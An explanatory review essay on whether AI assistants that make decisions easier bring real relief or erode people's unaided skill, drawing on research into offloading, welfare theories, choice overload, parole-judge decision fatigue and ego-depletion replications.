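# Telling relief from lost capacity when AI makes decisions easier

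## Why feeling less burdened does not settle the question

People now ask AI assistants which flight to book or whether a rash needs a doctor, and at work many start from a recommendation that a program has already made. Deciding takes time and can be unpleasant, so someone who does less of it may well feel better. But she is not necessarily better off, because she may also lose the ability to decide well alone. Researchers have studied parts of this problem for decades, starting well before AI assistants existed.

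Ruth and Helen, two invented claims assessors at the same insurance company, decide which claims to pay at once and which to investigate. Six months after the company gives them both an AI assistant, their scores on a questionnaire about stress at work have fallen by the same amount. Ruth has the assistant pull the facts out of a long file and then makes up her own mind, while Helen accepts whatever it recommends. Without the assistant, Ruth would do the job about as well as she did before she had it, but Helen would not. The questionnaire doesn't show this difference. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) calls a loss like Helen's "asymptomatic".

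The following cases cover jam displays, judges and nurses who make decisions all day, search engines, satellite navigation, school fractions, doctors, and deliberately wrong AI advice. The last cases cover people who give up ChatGPT for two weeks and people who ask a chatbot about their own lives.

### Burden, relief and lost capacity

Decision burden is the time, effort and unease involved in making a choice. These can change independently. An assistant might halve the time Helen spends on a claim but leave her more uneasy about it. Relief is a real gain in welfare from a lighter decision burden. A lower stress score is evidence of relief, sometimes good evidence, but it is not relief itself.

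Lost capacity means a lasting, though not necessarily total, decline in what a person can judge or do without the aid. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, treats skill loss as gradual and partial, happening as people practice less. Helen may no longer be able to spot a forged invoice but still recognize a burst pipe.

Both women use the assistant for cognitive offloading. The standard definition, from Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), is physical action that changes what a task requires a person to process and so lowers the mental demand. Tilting your head to look at a rotated picture counts, and so does setting a phone reminder. Armitage and Redshaw point out in *Can you help me?* (2024) that people also offload onto each other, and have done so for generations. Danaher mentions in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018) that his accountant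 does his tax returns, which few people would consider a serious loss.

Offloading is a neutral word, and people disagree about its consequences. Danaher presents the two sides through Alfred North Whitehead and Nicholas Carr. Whitehead, a philosopher, argued in 1911 that people can do only a limited amount of hard thinking and should save it for the moments that matter. By that reasoning, an assistant that handles trivial decisions leaves more thought for important ones. Carr objected in his 2014 book on automation that this assumes people put the saved effort into something better and keep their ability to think while the machine does the work. If that ability weakens, they have less of it to use when it matters. Neither premise is absurd, and Whitehead could be right about one user of a tool while Carr is right about another.

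AI may also differ from older aids. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that earlier tools stored information and did calculations but left people to compose their thoughts, whereas a chatbot can do the composing too. They present this as a hypothesis with early and limited support, and that caution seems warranted.

Aided performance is how well someone does with a tool, and unaided performance is how well she does without it. Because one can improve while the other declines, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, want researchers to assess them separately. For the person alone, they list four things that a stress questionnaire doesn't cover: unassisted performance, what she retains over time, whether she can transfer it to new tasks, and whether she can spot an error unprompted.

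### Three accounts of welfare

If relief is a gain in welfare, the verdict on Helen depends on what welfare is, and philosophers have not agreed on that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes hedonism as the view that a person's well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For a hedonist, Helen's lower stress is a gain, as large as Ruth's if their feelings match. Her lost skill matters only if it makes her feel worse later, for example when the assistant fails. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life without your knowing they were unreal. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. Hedonists have replies, and *Well-Being* warns against dismissing their view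 because of one thought experiment.

A more practical worry about reports of feeling is that people adjust their wishes to what they can expect, as the economist Amartya Sen pointed out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates these "adaptive preferences" with people who are objectively very sick but may sincerely report that they are well. Someone who no longer expects to judge a claim for herself may likewise not miss doing so.

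A second account defines a good life by what the person wants. In its informed version, the best life for a person is the one she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. To apply this to Helen, we would tell her how accurate she now is without the assistant and how often it fails, then ask whether she would still accept the trade. The easier days are a gain if she would, but otherwise she has lost something she never agreed to give up.

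The condition about being informed matters a great deal here, and so does considering a whole life. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, with a free and endless supply. If welfare were just a running total of satisfied desires, becoming addicted would increase it. Dependence on an assistant could be similar, since the less Helen can do alone, the more often she will want help and get it. Another of the encyclopedia's examples is an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what working as a cook or a gardener would be like. A trainee who has never assessed a claim unaided similarly lacks the experience to judge when her manager asks whether she minds relying on the assistant.

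The capability approach, which Sen pioneered and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, defines welfare by what people are able to do and be. A capability is a real opportunity, whether or not anyone takes it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because the polling station is 200 kilometers away and she has no transport. A woman who could vote but stays at home still has the capability. Sen distinguished fasting from starving in the same way, since to fast is to go hungry "when one does have other options". Suppose Ruth and Helen both let the assistant decide a dull claim on a Friday afternoon. Only Ruth is choosing not to judge it, because Helen couldn't judge it herself.

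Of these accounts, only the capability approach implies that losing an unused ability is bad in itself. A hedonist can regret the loss of Helen's skill because it may make her miserable, and a desire theorist can regret it because she would want the skill back. If she would never need, miss or want the skill, neither has a reason to regret the loss.

But the capability approach does not simply count against AI assistants either. Capabilities depend on outside resources as well as on skill. A bicycle makes a person mobile only if she can ride it and there are decent roads. With an assistant that is always available, Helen can still get claims right, though not by herself. Whether the ability to do this alone deserves protection is a further judgment, and it will differ from task to task. The encyclopedia's example of a capability with no moral weight is the ability to choose between two equally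 good brands of washing liquid, and it is hard to see why anyone should mind if an assistant took over that decision permanently.

### What a low score without the tool can mean

The obvious way to find out whether Helen has lost capacity is to take the assistant away. In a withdrawal test, researchers have people who have been using an aid work without it, then compare them with people who never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes the usual design, in which researchers measure performance before people get the aid, while they use it, and after it is taken away.

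If Helen does badly, the assistant may have eroded her skill. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had, through lack of use. To show it, a researcher needs evidence that Helen had the skill before, either from an earlier score or, failing that, from a very good comparison group.

A trainee who joined the company last month might get the same low score without having lost anything. She never learned to assess claims, because the assistant did the work that would have taught her. Riva and colleagues, following work on medical training, call this never-skilling. The harm may be just as great, but her past scores cannot reveal it, because the skill she lacks is one she would have developed without the assistant. She has to be compared with similar trainees who learned without the tool. The remedy also differs, since a refresher course is of little use to someone who never learned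 the skill.

Helen might also be trying less. After six months of spending thirty seconds on each claim, twenty minutes with a paper file will seem absurd to her, and she may guess. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar mechanism in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, in which quick answers shift people's sense of how long a task ought to take. Her skill could still be intact. Offering her a bonus for correct decisions would help show whether it is, as would recording how long she spends and how often she gives up. If she still gives up when the stakes are high, the distinction between lost skill and reduced effort starts to matter less, because her skill doesn't protect anyone if she won't use it.

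The removal itself may also have disrupted her work. Her screen looks different, her routine is gone, and people tend to work worse on their first morning with unfamiliar equipment. If so, her score should recover with some practice and no retraining. Riva and colleagues point out that a drop right after withdrawal may reflect motivation or adaptation to changed conditions. Lost capacity lasts by definition, so a single test on the first morning cannot establish it.

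Good study design can separate some of these explanations. Liu and colleagues gave people a short test before giving some of them an AI, which guards against comparing groups that differed in skill from the start. They measured effort by letting everyone skip problems without penalty. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar with worked solutions or general tips, and later removed it too, so that both groups experienced a change of screen. The skipping measure is the weakest of the three, because people have less reason to attempt a problem they cannot do, but it is still far more informative than a score alone.

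People may also absorb an AI's mistakes and so acquire a distorted competence, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls mis-skilling. This overlaps with losing a skill. If the assistant has been wrong about water damage for six months, Helen may now be confidently wrong about it too.

### A break-even calculation

Even a proven loss of skill does not show that Helen is worse off overall, because she does her job better with the assistant than she did before it arrived. In this invented example, she used to decide 80% of claims correctly, and now decides 90% correctly with the assistant and 70% without it.

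Compared with before she used the assistant, Helen is ten percentage points more accurate when it is available and ten points less accurate when it is missing. On accuracy alone, then, she is better off as long as it is available for more than half of her decisions, and hardly any employer would keep a tool less reliable than that.

That treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. The assistant might fail after a flood, for example, when the system is overloaded and the claims are large. Suppose an error does ten times as much harm when the assistant is missing. She still gains ten points on 1 − *p* of decisions, but each point she loses on the rest now counts ten times as much. She breaks even when 1 − *p* equals 10*p*, so *p* is one eleventh, or about 9%.

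The table applies these figures to 1,000 decisions on either side of that line. An ordinary error counts as one unit, and an error made while the assistant is unavailable counts as ten. Ruth also scores 90% with the assistant but still scores 80% without it. The stress scores run from 0 to 100.

| | Assistant missing in 5% of decisions | Assistant missing in 15% of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of Helen's errors before she had it | 290 | 470 |
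| Cost of Helen's errors now | 245 | 535 |
| Cost of Ruth's errors now | 195 | 385 |
| Helen's stress score, before and now | 60, then 45 | 60, then 45 |

Helen is better off than before in one column and worse off in the other, but her stress score is the same in both. This could happen in practice, because she could fill in the questionnaire during a quiet month before the flood, and errors she never hears about cause her no stress. The questionnaire has some value, since frequent failures that she noticed would probably raise her score. But whether she is better or worse off depends on how accurate she is on her own, how often failures occur and how serious an error is, and a stress score measures none of these.

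Ruth does better than Helen in both columns, so Helen has lost something even where she does better than she used to. Whether someone is better off than before and whether she has lost anything are different questions, and people who argue about AI and skill often answer one when asked the other.

Relief still counts in the calculation, but its size alone does not determine the result. Suppose Helen values the easier work as much as five points of accuracy on every decision made with the assistant. The break-even then rises from 50% to 60% when all errors are equally harmful, and from about 9% to about 13% when errors made without the assistant are ten times as harmful.

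### Some terms from the research

A withdrawal test measures what people can do alone. It does not show whether they still exercise judgment when they have the aid, which is most of the time. To test that, researchers use a wrong-advice test, in which they deliberately make some of the aid's answers wrong and see whether users notice. The two tests can give different results. Ruth could be able to assess a claim by herself and still accept a bad recommendation at the end of a long day.

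Researchers report many results as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. For example, if two groups average 74 and 70 on a test and the standard deviation is 20, *d* is 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large, though a small effect on an important decision can deserve more attention than a large one on a trivial task.

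Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they analyze the data. Without it, a team can try many comparisons and report the one that worked, perhaps without fully realizing it. This matters a good deal for the older research on choice and fatigue.

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a product for a time and compare them with users who carry on. Random selection is important because people who give up a product on their own differ from those who keep it. The method is weaker when the break is short, because a skill that faded over a year may not return in two weeks, and part of what researchers measure in the first days may just be the nuisance of breaking a habit.

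## Fewer options: jam displays, replications and shortlists

The simplest way to make a decision easier is to remove some of the options. A shop can stock fewer brands, and an AI assistant can suggest three flights instead of two hundred. Consumer psychologists have argued for decades about whether this leaves people better off, and their best-known evidence comes from a study of jam displays.

### Jam and chocolate

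In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published an experiment in which they set up a tasting table at the entrance of an upscale grocery store in California. The table sometimes held 6 exotic jams and sometimes 24. Everyone who came up to it got a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand, which let the researchers track how many people went on to buy one. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that 60% of passers-by stopped at the larger display, against 40% at the smaller one. But only 3% of the people who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

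Those last two figures leave out everyone who walked past, but the smaller display also sold more when they are counted. Out of every 100 passers-by, about 12 bought jam when there were 6 on the table (30% of the 40 who stopped), and about 2 did when there were 24 (3% of the 60 who stopped). The result therefore can't be explained by the bigger display attracting browsers who would never have bought anything.

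Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from either 6 or 30 chocolates. Those who had 30 enjoyed choosing more, but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they chose 5.5 out of 7, while those who had 6 rated theirs 6.3. The researchers then offered everyone a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part, and 48% of the people who had chosen from 6 took it, compared with 12% of those who had chosen from 30.

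Choice overload is the claim that too many options make people choose less often or feel worse about their choice. It conflicts with most economic models, in which extra options cannot hurt because people can ignore them. If overload is common, an assistant that hides most of the available flights may help its users.

Neither experiment quite shows that people with fewer options were better off. A shopper who leaves without jam saves a few dollars and may not have wanted any. The chocolate ratings are closer to a measure of welfare, but they are mixed, since people who chose from 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more but liked their chocolate less.

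### The replications

Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, about twice as many as in the original, and the size of the display made practically no difference. Rainer Greifeneder found no difference with exotic chocolates, and another attempt with jelly beans also failed to find one. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes these attempts and pools the results of 50 published and unpublished experiments in a meta-analysis, with 63 separate comparisons covering 5,036 people. On average, the small sets had 7 options and the large ones 34.

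They counted overload as a positive effect and a benefit from more options as a negative one. The average effect size was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, and even the top of that range would be a small effect.

An average near zero could mean that nothing happens anywhere, or that real effects in both directions cancel out. Here the results varied considerably more than chance would likely produce. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimate the variance of the true effects at 0.12, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the true effects followed a bell curve, about 30% of situations would produce overload of 0.2 or more, and about a quarter would produce a benefit of at least that size from having more options. The bell curve is only an assumption. When they dropped the six highest and six lowest results, most of the excess variation disappeared, though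 dropping the extremes would make almost any collection of results look more uniform.

The published studies also reported more overload than the unpublished ones, by 0.27 after adjusting for other differences between studies. Newer experiments found less overload than older ones. The researchers suspect that surprising results are easiest to publish while they are new.

### When more options do harm

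Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, pooled 99 results from 7,202 people and came to a different conclusion. They argue that overload is more likely when the options are complex to compare, for example because several are attractive and none is clearly best; when the task is difficult, perhaps because time is short; when people don't know what they like; or when they mainly want to get the decision over with. After accounting for these four conditions, they find a significant overall effect.

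Some experiments in the 2010 meta-analysis show how much conditions can change the effect of a larger set. The table gives that effect for four of them, and positive numbers again indicate overload.

| What people chose | Easier condition | Effect | Harder condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | Clear preferences beforehand | −0.36 | No clear preferences | 0.72 |
| Pencils | Described by 1 attribute | −0.12 | Described by 6 attributes | 0.81 |
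| MP3 players | Described by 4 attributes | −0.28 | Described by 9 attributes | 0.54 |
| Chocolates, another study | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |

Each comparison involved fewer than a hundred people, and the one under time pressure only 21, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. But they help explain how both meta-analyses can be right. The two effects in the first row average 0.18, which looks weak and unimportant, although one group was a good deal worse off with more chocolates and the other was better off. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated the average effect across existing experiments, while Chernev and colleagues looked at when having more options leaves people worse off.

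Zhang and Xu (2021) offer a more general explanation in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*. Nearly all the experiments compared just two set sizes. If satisfaction rises with the number of options up to some point and then falls, their results depend on where those two sizes lie relative to the peak.

Suppose satisfaction drops by one point for every option above or below a person's ideal number. Someone whose ideal is 10 is four points below her best with 6 jams and fourteen below it with 24, so she shows choice overload. Someone whose ideal is 20 is happier with 24 than with 6. Someone whose ideal is 15 is nine points below her best either way, so an experiment on people like her would find no difference. All three can have too many options, but comparing 6 jams with 24 would show this only for the first.

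If people differed only in how steeply their satisfaction falls, and not in where it peaks, studies of the same two displays would disagree about the size of the effect but not its direction. Using a mathematical model and simulations, Zhang and Xu argue that the conflicting results in this literature are likely only if there is a peak and its position varies between situations. They conclude that choice overload is real. Scheibehenne and colleagues had looked for such a curve by plotting the effects against the size of the larger set and found almost no sign of one, but a moving peak would be hard to see in that kind of plot. Someone designing an assistant may know that a peak exists and still not know where it is for flights, or for a particular traveler.

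Explaining the failures by conditions also faces a real objection. After Chernev and colleagues criticized the 2010 meta-analysis in a short comment, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011), in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, left out every comparison in which people had strong prior preferences or were short of time. The average effect across the remaining 56 was still only 0.04. People had no strong prior preferences in 58 of the original 63 comparisons, so if being unsure what you like were enough to cause overload, the overall average should have been well above zero. The three researchers also warned that choice overload could become a "moving goalpost" if its supporters leave its conditions vague.

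This was a good argument against relying on any single condition. It is weaker against the later 2015 analysis, which considers four conditions together. Still, researchers found these conditions largely by sorting through past results, and the list keeps growing. Misuraca and colleagues reviewed 49 articles and added brand names, among other things. In one experiment, people choosing from 24 mobile phones showed overload only when the phones had no brand names. Grouping the options can also help, even with uninformative labels such as "A" and "B". Each of these conditions is plausible, but a designer trying to predict overload for a new kind of choice would have to guess how they combine.

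### Too few options

Laboratory studies can't show how often people have too many options, because the researchers set the number. Elena Reutskaja and colleagues instead asked 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States about choices in their own lives. The survey covered soft drinks, cars, homes, doctors, jobs and education. For each, people estimated how many options they had, said how many they would ideally like, and rated how satisfied they were.

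People reported having fewer options than they wanted 51% of the time and more than they wanted only 14% of the time, according to *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem* in Behavioral Scientist. The researchers call having too few options "choice deprivation". People reported too many options 6% of the time in Russia and 5% in India. Large numbers of Americans did report too many options, but mainly for homes and soft drinks.

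Having too few options was also more strongly linked to dissatisfaction than having too many. Among Americans choosing a doctor, the drop in satisfaction associated with too few options could be six times as large as that associated with too many. For some kinds of choice in Japan and China, having more options than people wanted was not associated with lower satisfaction.

Because this is a survey, it cannot establish what causes what. Someone may say she had too few doctors to choose from when she really just dislikes the one she has. People may also say they would like more options and then not enjoy having them, just as shoppers were more likely to stop at the table with 24 jams. But if overload were widespread, it is hard to see how these problems could lead people to complain of too little choice more than three times as often as too much. The survey is a good reason not to assume that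 an assistant's users want fewer options.

Offering a single suggestion is an extreme way to narrow a choice. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* (Yeung, Leung and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 652 people in Hong Kong were offered 1, 4 or 16 mental health exercises, any of which they could decline. The odds that someone would do an exercise were three to four times as high with 4 or 16 exercises as with one. People offered more than one were also more satisfied with their decision, by 0.24 standard deviations with 4 exercises and 0.36 with 16.

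People with more symptoms of anxiety were more satisfied with their exercise, and felt it had helped them more, when they chose from 16 rather than from a short list. Yeung and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because anxiety leaves less attention for comparing things. They call the evidence tentative, and suggest that distressed people may have more need of an exercise that suits them, which a longer list is more likely to contain.

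### Choosing a film with less effort

An assistant can also make a choice easier without removing options, by filling the list with things its user will probably like or by letting her mark favorites first. In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both methods at a Korean university while tracking people's eye movements and recording their brain activity with scalp electrodes.

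Participants first looked through 200 film posters and set aside the films they had already seen. They rated each remaining film twice, from 1 to 11, on how much they wanted to watch it. Each person then made 160 choices from sets of 6, 12, 16 or 24 posters. Half the choices were meant to be easy and half hard, in random order. Participants knew they would watch a short review of one of their chosen films at the end. After every choice they rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had enjoyed choosing, how satisfied they were with the film, how confident they were that it was the best choice, and how much regret they felt.

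In the first experiment, with usable data from 17 people, the easy sets came from each person's 48 highest-rated films and the hard sets from 48 films with low ratings. This imitates a film recommender that predicts your taste very well. In the second, 28 other people bookmarked films they liked before making their choices. The easy sets came from a pool that included their bookmarks, and the hard sets from unbookmarked films with the same ratings.

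| | First experiment, hard | First experiment, easy | Second experiment, hard | Second experiment, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per choice | 7.38 | 5.85 | 6.30 | 5.47 |
| Share of posters looked at | 81% | 69% | 77% | 69% |
| Enjoyment of choosing | 2.88 | 5.36 | 3.75 | 4.48 |
| Satisfaction with the film | 3.97 | 5.46 | 4.32 | 4.84 |
| Confidence in the choice | 3.25 | 2.01 | 2.43 | 2.00 |
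| Regret | 2.92 | 5.69 | 4.44 | 5.17 |

People chose faster from the easy sets, enjoyed choosing more and were more satisfied with the result. They were also less confident and felt more regret. All of these differences were statistically significant. Brain recordings showed that when someone looked at a poster in an easy set, several of the brain's responses peaked earlier, and a dip in alpha waves that usually accompanies attention was shallower. Seo and colleagues take this to mean that people examined fewer posters and thought less about each one.

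Choice quality was the person's rating of the film they chose minus their rating of the highest-rated film on the screen, so a score of zero meant they had picked their own favorite. In the first experiment, people chose worse from the easy sets than from the hard ones, and increasingly so as the sets grew. In the second, choice quality was the same for easy and hard sets, and it fell for both as the number of posters increased.

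The researchers conclude that when a choice is easier, people don't use the effort they save to compare the options more carefully. Choice overload therefore persists, and simplifying a decision "can backfire". If that is right, an assistant that makes a decision feel easier could make the decision worse, even though its users would enjoy the process more.

### Did they really choose worse?

The times, eye movements and brain recordings all provide convincing evidence that people saved effort. The evidence that they lost anything by it is much weaker.

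In the first experiment, ratings varied more within the easy sets (a standard deviation of 1.07 points) than within the hard sets (0.41), so errors could be larger in the easy sets. If a person rates every film in a set nearly the same, even a random pick will be rated close to the best one.

Suppose someone picks a poster at random from each set, and the ratings follow a bell curve. In the easy sets, the best of 6 posters would on average be 1.4 points above her pick, and the best of 24 would be 2.1 points above it. In the hard sets, the gaps would be 0.5 and 0.8. Although she puts no effort into either kind of set, by this measure she would choose worse from the easy ones, and the difference would grow with the number of posters. The results of the first experiment follow the same pattern.

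Seo and colleagues examined the spread of the ratings to see whether it explained how hard people worked. It did not, since people took about as long over sets with a wide spread as over sets with a narrow one. That leaves open whether the spread inflated the errors. The participants were not choosing at random, and real ratings on an 11-point scale don't follow a neat bell curve, so they may well have chosen somewhat worse from the easy sets. One way to find out would be to compare each person's error with that of a random pick from the same posters.

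The decline in larger sets also needs careful interpretation. The best of 24 films is usually better than the best of 6, by about 0.7 standard deviations if the ratings follow a bell curve. Someone choosing from 24 can therefore fall further short of the best available film and still end up with a better one than she would have chosen from 6. This is a weaker kind of overload than in the chocolate experiment, where people with more options liked their chocolate less. Experiments cited in *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* have also found that people choose more randomly from larger sets, which would lead to some decline.

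The second experiment avoids the problem of unequal spread, because the researchers matched the ratings in the two pools. People chose equally well in 13% less time. That looks like relief, and there is no obvious reason why they should have used the 0.83 seconds they saved on a decision that was already going as well as before. The experiment gives no sign of a loss of quality, though with 28 people it could have missed a small one.

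Even so, the case for relief has some gaps. The time people spent bookmarking isn't subtracted from the time saved. They saved a little over a minute over the 80 easy choices, and going through about 185 posters to mark favorites could easily have taken longer. The bookmarks also didn't make a real shortlist. On average, people had bookmarked only 19 of the 48 films in the easy pool, and they still chose from up to 24 posters at once. That is rather different from an online shop that shows you only the five items you saved.

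The larger gap is in explaining the regret. In both experiments, people spent less time but felt more regret and less confidence, and such unease is also part of decision burden. Seo and colleagues suggest that people second-guessed choices they had made too quickly. But turning down a film you would have liked may simply be unpleasant, and the easy sets contained more such films. In that case, thinking longer would not remove the regret, because it has little to do with effort. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by requiring some people to spend longer on the same easy sets.

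The researchers call saving the effort a reasonable response when there is little to gain, as is often the case with a screen full of attractive films. Whitehead's argument requires only that people spend the saved thought on something better, which need not be the same decision. The experiments did not track whether participants did so, and without a withdrawal test they can't show lost capacity either.

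It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond films. The participants were 18 to 32 years old and mostly students, and they risked nothing worse than a dull film review. They got no bonus for choosing well, so we can't tell whether people who missed the best film were unable to find it or didn't care enough to look. Someone choosing health insurance might spend the freed effort on the small print because so much depends on it, or might find the small print so tedious that she accepts the first plan on the list. Seo and colleagues treat this as an open question.

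### An assistant that narrows the options

None of this supports a general rule that fewer options are better or worse. Someone who builds an assistant to narrow choices has to show that it helps with the kind of choice in question. The jam result would not have predicted the result for the mental health exercises, although both experiments varied the number of unfamiliar options people were offered.

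The easy sets in the film experiments also favored the idea of an assistant, because they came from people's own ratings or bookmarks. A real assistant has to guess what its user likes and will sometimes leave out the option she would have preferred. Measuring the quality of a choice against the best option on the screen would miss that omission. Suppose the best flight for a traveler costs $310, but the assistant shows her three others, the cheapest of which costs $390, and she takes that one. By the film experiments' measure she has chosen perfectly, and she may be delighted with how easy it was, but she has paid $80 more than she needed to.

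That could still be worthwhile if going through the full list would have taken her an evening. To find out, a researcher could randomly give some travelers the full list and others the assistant's three flights, then compare both groups' choices with the best flight on the full list. The researcher should also measure how long each group took to choose. Asking travelers whether they had enough options would be less informative, because those given three flights wouldn't know what the assistant had left out.

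An assistant can also help without shortening the list. Seo and colleagues cite a randomized trial of digital contraception counseling in which a system guided people through ranked alternatives. People who used it discussed more of the options in depth and made substantially better decisions. This suggests that people will sometimes put effort into a choice if the help is designed to encourage it.

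Researchers also have to decide which results count as a benefit. Chernev and colleagues concluded that satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off a choice and the likelihood of switching were interchangeable as measures of choice overload. In both film experiments, however, regret changed significantly with the number of posters while satisfaction did not, and when the sets became easier, satisfaction and regret rose together. Confidence did not track the quality of people's choices either, since it fell in the second experiment although they chose just as well. In both experiments, a company would have reported a clear success if it had asked its users only about satisfaction, but a failure if it had asked only about regret.

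## Many decisions in a row: judges, willpower and nurses

An assistant can also make a decision outright instead of narrowing it down. A common argument for this is that deciding tires people, so sparing them the small decisions will help them make the important ones better. The argument depends on decision fatigue, the claim that people decide worse or put in less effort after making many decisions in a row. The most famous evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings in Israel, which legal scholars often cite when they debate the use of AI in courts.

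### The parole judges

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, examined 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. Most of the prisoners were asking for parole, and the rest wanted to change the terms of their parole or imprisonment. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each, and took two meal breaks that divided the day into three sessions.

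At the start of a session, the judges granted about 65% of requests. By the end they granted almost none, and after the break they returned to about 65%. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for the crime, time served and previous imprisonments.

They suggested that judges tire of deciding and fall back on the easiest ruling, which is to leave things as they are. Refusing does seem easier. The judges spent an average of 5.2 minutes on a refusal and 7.4 minutes on an approval, and their written verdicts were about half as long when they refused. The number of cases a judge had already heard predicted refusals better than the time that had passed, although the two rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

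A meal break gives a judge rest, food and perhaps a better mood, and the study couldn't show which of these mattered. This is important for anyone who wants to use the result to justify an AI assistant. If the judges were just hungry, an earlier meal would have helped them, and giving them fewer cases would have done little good.

### Case order and the clock

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected in 2011 that the order of the cases was not random. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. Such prisoners are less likely to get parole at any hour, so refusals would be more common just before the break even if no judge got tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that approvals still declined when they controlled for lawyers. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect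 revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was as steep with that control as without it.

Glöckner's own objection is based on approvals taking longer. A judge who never tired but wanted to eat on time could guess from the thickness of a file roughly how long the next case would take. With 15 minutes left, she would start almost any case. With five minutes left, she would have time for only 12% of the cases she would approve, but 46% of those she would refuse. If she approved 36% of requests overall, about 4 approvals and 29 refusals out of every 100 cases would still fit, so only 13% of the cases she could hear would end in parole. She would put off the longer cases until after the break, which would raise the approval rate at the start of the next session.

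When Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases in random order with a one-hour limit on each session, approvals fell steeply toward the end, much as they had in Israel. But the explanation is incomplete. His simulated sessions began with approvals at about 45%, compared with 65% in the real sessions, and postponed cases cannot easily explain why real judges were also lenient first thing in the morning. Danziger and colleagues also say that the judges knew nothing about a case before it came up. When the simulated judge had no foresight, approvals dropped by only about 15 percentage points, and part of that drop came from how the original study had trimmed its data. Glöckner estimates that time management could account for 15 to 45 points of the roughly 60-point drop that Danziger and colleagues observed.

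Two of the original researchers have since helped collect new data from the same parole system. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analyzed 804 rulings and found that approvals fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on. They tested both objections. The presence of a lawyer did not explain the decline, and they found little sign that judges were aiming for a certain session length. An effect about half the original size therefore looks plausible, though it would be more convincing if an unconnected team had found it.

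Most research in this area leaves open whether later decisions are worse or only different, since a refusal may be the right ruling. Their study offers some evidence. Because a prisoner's place in the queue was largely a matter of luck, Meier and colleagues could use it to estimate the effects of early release. They found that a prisoner whose chance of parole was 10 percentage points higher was about 6 points less likely to return to prison. If the prisoners heard early and late were alike, some of the late refusals did harm. But the researchers do not say whether fatigue, hunger or mood led to those refusals.

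### Willpower as a limited store

Danziger and colleagues drew on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control and making choices both use up the same limited store of mental energy, so every choice leaves less for whatever comes next. If the theory were true, it would be a strong reason to hand small decisions to an assistant.

Psychologists usually test the theory with two tasks in a row. One group starts with a task that demands self-control and the other with an easier version. Both groups then do a second task that demands self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse on it. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), by Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, reports an effect size of 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15) across 23 laboratories that ran the same version of this experiment with a total of 2,141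 people. Glöckner calculates that the fall in parole approvals is equivalent to an effect size of 1.96, so if depletion explains that fall, it must be far stronger in a courtroom than in a laboratory.

The theory's defenders objected to the choice of tasks. Hagger and colleagues had used a fully computerized procedure because they considered the original ones "too elaborate or complex" for so many laboratories, according to Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory*. In *Misguided Effort With Elusive Implications*, Baumeister and Vohs (2016) questioned whether typing on a keyboard can stand in for self-control. Their doubt was reasonable, because scores on such computer tasks seem to be only weakly related to self-control in daily life. The psychologists who had designed the procedure accepted that their earlier result had not replicated but warned against drawing conclusions about ego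 depletion in general, the Association for Psychological Science reported.

Kathleen Vohs then led a larger test herself, with Schmeichel and other colleagues. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), 36 laboratories each used one of two procedures, testing 3,531 people in all. The effect size was 0.06 and not statistically significant. When the researchers included participants they had excluded under their own rules, it rose to 0.08 and became significant. The effect also seemed larger among people who said they felt more tired, but the researchers had not planned either analysis as a main test.

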